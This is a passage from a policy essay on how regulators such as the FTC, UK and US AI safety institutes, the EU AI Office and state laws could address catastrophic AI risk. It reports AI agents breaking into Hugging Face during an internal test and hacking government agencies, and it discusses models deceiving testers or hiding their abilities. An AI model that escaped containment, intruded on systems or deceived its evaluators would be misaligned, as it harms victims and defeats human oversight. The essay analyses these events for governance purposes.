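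Fixing small failures also does not always prevent large ones. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by the former secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken declining personal injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe, although preventing slips and falls does little to stop a refinery from exploding. An AI developer could likewise satisfy regulators about privacy and fraud while neglecting the possibility that a model would deceive its testers. Enforcement would reduce the larger danger only if officials chose cases about containment and dangerous abilities, which may not be the easiest to win.

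Companies may also respond to enforcement by disclosing less. Ohm's point about a "confession" relied on detailed reports of the July incident. If prosecutors treated every such report as a confession, lawyers would advise developers to write shorter ones. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that many incidents may never become public. An enforcer could reduce this problem by being more lenient with companies that report incidents promptly than with those that conceal them, or Congress could require reports.

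Teachout thinks the law deters companies well before anyone sues. She argues that investors avoid products that carry heavy liability, and that a company that wants to sell shares to the public must disclose material risks. If it admits that its product might destroy civilisation, investors will stay away and the company won't build the product. Liability did help make cars safer, and failure-to-warn lawsuits forced drug companies to disclose risks that regulators had missed.

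Her prediction about investors looks doubtful, because investors have continued to fund Anthropic despite Dario Amodei's public warnings. They may do so partly because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion caused a disaster that cost $20 trillion. Its owners would bear at most 5% of the loss, and if the disaster killed everyone, the company would pay nothing. Even perfect enforcement would therefore give the owners too little reason to be careful.

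### Acting before the harm

The main difficulty with relying on enforcement after the fact is that extinction would leave no plaintiff, prosecutor or judge. There might also be no earlier, smaller case to bring if a system behaved well until it was too powerful to stop. Liability could then prevent harm only through fear of a lawsuit that could never happen.

Supporters reply that officials can investigate and go to court before harm occurs. The FTC can demand documents or seek an injunction, and Khan wants investigations to find out what is going on "behind the curtain" at AI companies. Private groups are trying something similar. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California in September, as Liu reports. It asked for an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and did not ask for damages. OpenAI says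 the lawsuit has no merit.

An injunction of this kind is useful against a danger that officials can describe and connect to a particular law. If an agency found emails in which engineers warned that a test environment leaked, a judge could order the company to suspend the tests until it had fixed the leak. It would be much harder to persuade a judge to stop a model that had passed every test, on the theory that it was hiding its intentions. The company would bring its own experts, and the government might have no specific violation to cite. An injunction also binds people, so OpenAI's staff would have good reason to obey it, but they could guarantee their AI agents' compliance only if they knew how to control them.

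After the July breach, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading developers to shut down or restrict dangerous models, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. Officials could then act on evidence of danger without having to build a case about deception or unfair competition.

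## The view that extinction warnings distract regulators or serve the industry

Some critics distrust the alarm behind proposals like the AI Kill Switch Act, and they tend to conflate two claims. They say that talk of extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI is already harming, and that leading AI companies encourage the fear because it helps them get the rules they want. Either claim could be true without the other, since even a sincere warning can distract officials, and companies may encourage fear for their own benefit without distracting anyone.

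### Attention, money and present harms

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is one of the best-known people making the distraction claim. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she thinks AI companies are telling the public to "look over here" so that it overlooks environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adds the use of AI in war to these harms. In a 2023 editorial that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, the editors of *Nature* similarly called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of "actual risks".

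Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies AI's harms, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that AI executives market their products as "all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" when they should be discussing faulty, unreliable systems. A consumer regulator who comes to think of AI mainly in those terms might not check whether an ordinary product works as advertised.

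Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. If she is right, we should see less public worry, money or legislation devoted to present harms after a surge of concern about extinction than we would have seen without it.

### The survey experiments

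Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how extinction warnings affect public worry. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

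Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction claim were right, the same headlines should also have lowered ratings of present harms.

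| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
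| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjusted p-value accounts for the many comparisons the researchers made. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what we would expect if extinction warnings distracted people from present harms, though only the first is significant. The one decrease was in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred. It narrowly missed significance, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in the larger Study 3.

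People also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about the same. Many participants may therefore have used the scale to express general concern without comparing the size of the losses, which makes the impact scores hard to interpret.

The experiments tested one short burst of headlines on people signed up to a survey website, and months of alarming coverage might have a different effect. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. It concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action, and that people became more concerned when a message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. Warnings that fail to mobilise people are unlikely to distract them from their other worries.

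But both groups collected their data before September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, Axios reported. Extinction is now a much more familiar idea than it was to the people in these studies, so they might answer differently today.

### What surveys cannot show about an agency

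An agency has to divide its lawyers between the two dangers, a choice survey participants don't face when they can rate both nine out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the dangers, but they based their conclusion on the ratings. Even a ranking would show only what members of the public think, and an agency's priorities also depend on its leaders, its budget, and what the White House and Congress ask for.

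*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, draws the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence that extinction talk does not distract individuals, but leaves open whether it affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

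Most of the available evidence goes against the distraction claim, but it is rough. A better test would compare the hours an agency's staff spent on extinction risk and on present harms before and after a surge in extinction coverage, and those figures are not available. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement calling extinction from AI a global priority. That October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The FTC announced its Rite Aid case in December. In 2025, Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with a present harm.

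Donors also kept funding the critics. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's research institute $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave another $1.1 million over two. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three, roughly four times as much per year. Ten foundations then promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Extinction warnings may still have been a distraction, because funding might have grown faster without them.

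The British government's choices give the critics better support. At the AI summit it held in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with extreme dangers and one with democracy, rights and fairness. In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They justified the change mainly by national security and crime, so it can't be blamed entirely on extinction warnings. Still, it shows how an institution can drop one set of harms to concentrate on another, even if the public cares about both.

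There is therefore little evidence that extinction warnings distract the public, but it remains plausible that they distract institutions, especially small ones. The FTC could settle much of the argument about its own work by publishing how much staff time it spends on frontier developers and which other work has shrunk.

### Two versions of the capture claim

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's rules, or the officials who enforce them, come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. Andrew Ferguson suspects AI companies of attempting it. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a deliberate slowdown in AI development and for an antitrust exemption that would let rivals arrange it. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months.

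Ferguson responded on September 15 at Georgetown University. He did not name Anthropic and said he was giving his personal opinion. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In his view, they were "asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Business people call such a barrier a moat, and in October Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the administration had described the request in those terms.

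Ferguson had held this view for some time. In a speech in Seoul that the FTC (2025) published, he said AI might pose the first real challenge in decades to the big technology companies, and he feared that hasty regulation would "further entrench" them.

Gebru also accuses the companies of regulatory capture, but where Ferguson worries about heavy rules that small competitors could not afford, she worries about light ones that would excuse the market leaders. She told Democracy Now! that the companies were lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. The leading companies should be asking for licences and compulsory tests if Ferguson is right, but resisting anything binding if Gebru is.

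### What the companies have lobbied for

OpenAI has both asked for regulation and lobbied against it. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, urged a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful models, as Ferguson's theory predicts. But in 2022, as *Time* magazine later revealed, the company had lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk under the AI Act. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws. Two months later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

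In 2024 California legislators passed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed a lighter replacement, which Newsom signed in 2025.

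The companies and their leaders have since backed opposite sides in elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules, particularly state rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

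Most of this record fits Gebru's version better than Ferguson's. Large developers have often warned of grave dangers in general, then fought the specific bills that would have bound them. The voluntary White House accord also looks like the self-policing Gebru describes, although it did not protect the companies from scrutiny. The FTC's investigation became public one day after executives signed the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Anthropic is the main exception because it has supported some binding rules, and Ferguson's suspicion fits it best. A company may also support a mild law to avoid a stricter one, so its endorsement does not prove that it is acting in the public interest.

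Ferguson's version has another problem. In August 2026 he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the main competitive risks lay in chips, electricity and construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If newcomers struggle mainly to get chips and power, safety tests probably aren't what keeps them out. If the tests cost $10 million, they would add 1% to the cost of a $1 billion model and 50% to the cost of a $20 million model. They would shut out small rivals only if legislators required small rivals to run them.

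### Why a selfish motive doesn't make a warning false

Some critics think the AI industry uses fear to sell its product as well as to shape the law. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who say their work might end humanity are also saying that it is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Many people took the same view of Evan Hubinger's public warning in September, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Axios reported that people commonly saw the warning as either a communications blunder or "fear marketing". But Hubinger had also said that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, under human control. He would be unlikely to tell future shareholders this if he only wanted their money.

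Even if every executive who warns of extinction were doing it for profit, AI could still be dangerous. Companies that sell smoke alarms have a good reason to talk about fires, but fires are still a real danger. Executives can also have a financial reason to dismiss a risk. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, and *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction ‘absurd’* (Mollman, 2023) reports his view that such debates waste the public's attention. Customers might hesitate to buy a product they thought could kill them, so Gomez had a commercial reason to dismiss the danger, but that alone doesn't make him wrong either.

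But an interested party's warning is weaker evidence than an independent one. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is seriously dangerous, and the developer would call it dangerous 90% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it weren't, because alarming claims attract customers. The developer's warning should raise the official's estimate only to about 22%. If an independent tester would warn about 60% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones, the tester's warning should raise the estimate from 20% to 60%.

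Officials therefore have good reason to listen to people outside the companies, many of whom are worried. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who has spent most of his career in academia, signed the statement on extinction that year. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine critical of technology companies, to "be afraid, and regulate aggressively". These people have incentives too, since frightening predictions attract readers and some safety charities depend on donors who fear extinction. But they wouldn't profit from a rule that kept new AI companies out of the market.

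### How motive should affect a rule

A company can be right about a danger and still try to shape the law in its own favour. Congress required federal meat inspection in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in Chicago's meatpacking plants and government investigators confirmed that conditions were bad. The big packers came to accept inspection, partly because foreign buyers no longer trusted American meat, but they lobbied hard over the terms. Congress dropped a proposed fee on packers, which left taxpayers to pay for the inspectors, and it dropped a requirement to put dates on canned meat.

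Legislators who accept the warnings about AI should still look closely at who pays, who is exempt and who designs the tests. A licence for every general-purpose model would favour companies that already have large legal departments. A duty that applied only to the biggest developers would put the cost on them. California's 2025 law takes a similar approach, reserving its fullest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators should also consider a safety duty separately from anything a company wants in return, such as immunity from lawsuits. Rivals might need antitrust permission to agree on a slowdown, but no company needs it to test its own models or report its own accidents.

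Ferguson's suspicion is useful here because it gives officials a reason to doubt a company's preferred wording and to ask its smaller competitors what the rule would cost them. But it doesn't show that AI is safe, and the lobbying record doesn't support the idea that the industry as a whole wants strict safety rules.

### Safeguards that serve both concerns

People who worry about extinction often respond to the distraction claim by arguing that concern about extinction and concern about AI's present harms support each other. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this argument in general terms. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes a more specific connection, in which today's AI harms society and politics in ways that make other existential risks worse. If AI-generated falsehoods destroyed trust in health officials, for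 instance, a government might be unable to contain an engineered pandemic.

Some safeguards also address both concerns. After the July breach, Hugging Face's customers needed to know whether the models had taken their data, and safety researchers needed to know how the models had got out. A prompt and honest incident report would have helped both groups. Independent testing can likewise reveal that a facial recognition system misidentifies shoppers or that a chatbot will help someone design a pathogen.

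The overlap has limits, however. Testing whether a model helps with bioweapons will not show whether a hiring tool rejects older applicants, and a bias audit would not expose a model that hid its abilities from testers. Pausing the training of more powerful models would not help someone whom an existing system had wrongly flagged as a thief. When an agency has to choose between safeguards like these, Bender and Gebru are right that time spent on one danger is taken from the other. It can postpone many of those choices by starting with incident reports and independent tests.

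## The view that specialist safety bodies should lead, and the powers they hold

Incident reports and independent tests are useful only if someone competent runs the tests, reads the reports and can act on the findings. People who hold the fourth view want a public body with its own scientists to do this, and would give a consumer agency at most a supporting role. Governments have set up several such bodies since 2023. As of December 2026, the British and American ones can test a model only if its developer lets them.

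### Why a specialist

At the Doha Forum on December 5, 2026, Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), argued for specialist testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), she wanted developers to open their advanced models to independent researchers before selling them, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine.

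Early access matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't recall them, so a tester who finds a dangerous ability a week after release is too late. The FTC usually examines a product after customers have started using it.

Testing a model also takes skills that lawyers and economists rarely have. If a model fails to write working attack code, a tester has to work out whether the model lacks the ability or was given poor instructions. Some of the most important tests also require classified information. To judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a tester must know which steps are hard, and governments classify some of that knowledge. Intelligence officers can also tell cleared staff what hostile groups are trying to do, which they would be reluctant to tell a consumer agency.

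A consumer agency takes much of its work from complaints, and people don't file complaints about a catastrophe before it happens. Ministers can instead tell a safety body to study what next year's models might do, and judge it by the quality of its warnings.

The thalidomide case shows what a specialist can achieve with legal power. In 1960 a company asked the US Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician at the agency, found the safety evidence thin. She had 60 days to respond, but the company could not sell the drug while she judged its application incomplete, so she kept asking for more data. In late 1961 doctors linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, very few of them in the United States. Kelsey needed her training to see that the evidence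 was weak and legal power to keep the company from ignoring her.

Unlike a medicine, an AI model can harm the public before it leaves the laboratory. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, which an inspector who waited for a product launch would have missed. Nuclear power, which Lina Khan also mentioned, is a closer comparison. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each plant, keeps inspectors there and can order a shutdown, so it supervises the dangerous activity itself. But nuclear inspectors can check temperatures and pressures against limits that engineers understand well. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model will escape its developer's control, so an AI inspectorate would begin with much weaker science.

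### Britain

The UK AI Security Institute comes close to the specialist body Metreweli has in mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than companies do. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. The institute is still tiny compared with the industry it studies. Metreweli put its funding at £80 million a year and worldwide spending on AI at more than £2 trillion.

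The institute has no legal power to make a company share a model. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) stated that the institute "is not a regulator". The MPs pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when officials and a company disagree about safety. The last gap may be the most serious, because a company could release a model even if the institute's testers concluded that it would help someone design a pathogen and the company's own testers disagreed.

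In October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan advised developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system," according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). No statute gave him the power to order them to follow this advice. The committee listed ten things missing from British law, including a power to halt deployment, compulsory incident reports, and controls on how developers use models internally before release.

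Ministers have moved some way towards binding rules. The Cabinet Office said in October that the government would consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI that evades human oversight. On October 19 the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents occur and stop them recurring. Detailed regulations would follow consultation with industry.

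Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment much more broadly. She says the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refused. A developer might be covered merely because an energy company relied on its model. Smith objects that ministers introduced these powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, when Parliament had almost no time to examine them. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even on Smith's reading, the law would reach developers through the essential services that use their models, which is narrower than a general duty to submit every frontier model for testing.

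Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected such a duty on December 6, the day after Metreweli's speech. He argued that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China, and that if Britain acted alone it might lose access to technology it needs for its defence. The government would rather seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027.

Smith cites figures relevant to his worry from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Britain had no frontier AI law, so something else must have caused the British delays. The extra four percentage points in the EU roughly indicate the effect of its stricter rules, of which the AI Act is only one. This looks like a modest sacrifice for protection against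 mass deaths. But a company might react more strongly if it had to hand over an unreleased model, and a few months without the best defensive tools could be harmful during a wave of AI-assisted hacking.

Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has the power to compel companies, which the institute lacks. Since April 2025 it has been able to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. But it has kept away from severe AI risk. When it opened a review of foundation models in 2023, it limited the review to competition and consumer protection and left safety and security to the government and other regulators.

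### The US federal government

The nearest American equivalent to the British institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and standards but does not regulate companies. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Under voluntary agreements with developers, its staff test models for abilities that threaten national security, such as hacking or helping with biological and chemical weapons.

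On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a wider but still voluntary system of federal access. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that companies may submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order (Fortune, 2026). The government had until August 1 to decide which models counted as "covered". Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) notes that the White House later said it had finished on time but did not disclose the criteria or who had reviewed them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a particular model should have gone to the testers. Thirty days is half of Kelsey's deadline, and testers who ran out of time could not hold a model back as she held back thalidomide.

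Members of Congress have proposed giving security agencies compulsory powers. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory review by the National Security Agency, backed by penalties. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their models and to report any shutdown to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Faegre Drinker, a company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

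The administration prefers negotiating with AI companies to regulating them. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised this approach on September 29, 2026. The same day, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

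The White House published the Accord's first deadlines on December 3, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline without any outsider having examined a model. The Accord sets no penalty for breaking these commitments, though the FTC might treat a broken public promise as deception.

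Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that negotiated these dates, and Andrew Ferguson is a vice chair. Ferguson therefore helps oversee a voluntary agreement with companies that his own agency, the FTC, is investigating for possible consumer harm. His role could help the FTC learn from officials who understand the technology, or make it awkward for him to sue a company that the White House regards as cooperative.

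The task force has also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, lists its three subjects as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last comes closest to loss of control. The task force began a 120-day term on October 15, which ends in about mid-February 2027. It can advise the President on new powers, but Congress would have to grant most of them.

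### California, New York and Illinois

Some states already impose binding duties on developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and limit severe risks from their models. They must report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Developers must also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models. The state attorney general enforces the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

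SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law covers AI that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. California has put loss of control into a statute that an attorney general can enforce, which Congress has not done.

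Their definition of a reportable incident is much narrower. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model undermines its developer's controls in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to draw out such behaviour. The breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, and it happened during an evaluation of hacking ability. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly argue that the company had no duty to report it under this law, although a safety body would want to study this kind of incident.

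New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the agency that ordinarily supervises banks and insurers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. This will make the Accord's promise of an outside auditor a legal duty for the companies the law covers.

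Neither California nor New York requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and the fines are small for large developers. A $1 million fine is 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $10 billion a year. Publicity may be a better deterrent, because a company that concealed a serious incident would have to explain itself to customers and investors.

California's attorney general, who already sues companies for false advertising, can now also sue an AI developer for failing to publish a safety framework. This suggests that a consumer regulator can enforce a catastrophic-risk law if legislators write one and send the technical reports to another agency. The arrangement is still largely untested, and the agency receiving the reports, such as an emergency services office or a banking department, may need to hire AI specialists before it can judge them.

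### The European AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers than any of the British or American safety bodies. It supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, which imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk". This term covers foreseeable large-scale damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The law's preamble mentions chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and models that copy themselves, so the Office can consider these dangers within its existing mandate.

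Developers of these models must test them, secure them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply.

If the Office suspects a problem, it can demand documents. If these don't resolve its concerns, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission may then order the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be about $300 million, or 300 times the most that California can impose for one violation.

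The Office's powers still have limits. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is doubtful that the Office could act if an unreleased model escaped during an internal test. If the Commission ordered a model off the European market, the developer could still run it in California, and the order would not keep the model out of Europe if it escaped human control.

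National authorities enforce most European consumer law and coordinate cross-border cases through an EU network. They have dealt with ordinary AI harms. Italy's competition and consumer authority, for example, obtained commitments from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to give users clearer warnings about false answers. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so national consumer authorities have little reason to take on systemic risk.

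### Australia and the table of powers

Australia divides the work similarly. The government announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2025 to test systems and advise officials, but not to punish companies. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can compel evidence and sue. In its best-known AI case, it alleges that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers over their options when it added its Copilot assistant to their software subscriptions and raised the price. Consumer law was poorly suited to the OpenAI agents' hacks of Australian government agencies, because the complaint was about an intrusion, not a misleading sale.

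| Body | Legal basis | Compulsory powers over developers | Catastrophic risk in its mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision, no statute | None | Yes |
| US CAISI | Commerce Department direction | None | Yes, as a threat to national security |
| White House task force | Presidential decision; the Accord is voluntary | None | Yes |
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Documents, model access, restriction or recall, fines | Yes, as systemic risk |
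| California emergency services office and attorney general | SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports, penalties | Yes |
| New York financial services department and attorney general | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks, incident reports, penalties | Yes |
| Illinois state authorities | SB 315, from January 2027 | Independent audits from 2028 | Yes |
| US FTC | FTC Act and other statutes | Documents, testimony, orders, penalties in some cases | Not expressly |
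| UK CMA | Consumer and competition statutes | Documents, orders, fines | Not expressly |
| EU national consumer authorities | National laws that apply EU directives | Documents, orders, fines | Not expressly |
| Australia's ACCC | Competition and consumer statutes | Documents, testimony, court action | Not expressly |

In Britain, in Australia and at the federal level in the United States, the bodies that understand frontier models cannot compel developers to cooperate. Consumer regulators can, but they lack the expertise and have no express mandate to deal with catastrophic risk. If CAISI asked a developer for the logs of a failed containment test, the developer could refuse. If the FTC demanded the same logs in an investigation, the developer would have to hand them over or fight in court, but the FTC's staff might not recognise the important entry.

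The EU has, at least on paper, given one office expertise, the power to compel cooperation and a mandate, so keeping these apart elsewhere is a choice that legislators can reverse. Until they do, a consumer regulator's main asset is its power to obtain evidence. The usefulness of that power depends on whether consumer law covers dangers that haven't yet hurt any consumers.

### Objections to a single lead agency

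A specialist body may grow too close to the industry. Its staff need the same rare skills as the companies' researchers, may have worked with them, and can multiply their pay by joining them. The risk is greater when companies give access to their models voluntarily, because a developer may withhold its next model from a body that embarrasses it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute depends on the goodwill of frontier companies and that its access to their models is under threat.

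Aviation, one of Metreweli's examples, has had a related problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The agency's staff did not fully understand a flight-control system that could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The agency had technical experts and ample legal power, but it relied too heavily on the manufacturer. The Accord has a similar weakness, since each company will hire its own auditor.

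Supporters of a specialist can reply that legal powers would make it more independent. ControlAI, a campaign group worried about extinction, wants Parliament to turn the institute into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. An institute with a statutory right to see every frontier model would not depend on developers' goodwill for access. Parliament could also make it publish its findings and stop its senior staff from leaving directly for jobs at a developer. These rules would not remove the temptation of a much larger salary, and they might make recruitment harder.

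Creating a regulator also takes time. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add most of those rules during negotiations because the proposal came before ChatGPT. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thought Britain might eventually need a new frontier AI regulator but noted disagreement about the timing, since safety standards and the science behind them were immature. Waiting would produce better rules if no disaster happened first.

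This objection is stronger against starting a new agency than against giving powers to an existing one. The British institute already has staff, tests and working relationships with developers, so Parliament could begin with a short law on access and incident reports and leave the harder question of licences until later.

Some people worry more about concentrating warnings and sensitive information in one agency. If that agency receives every warning and misjudges the important one, nobody else will catch the mistake. It might also attract attackers. Critics raised this concern about Gold Eagle, an American government clearing house for software vulnerabilities, because it would collect unfixed flaws on a single platform. A safety body that held unreleased models and weapons-related test results would be an even more tempting target.

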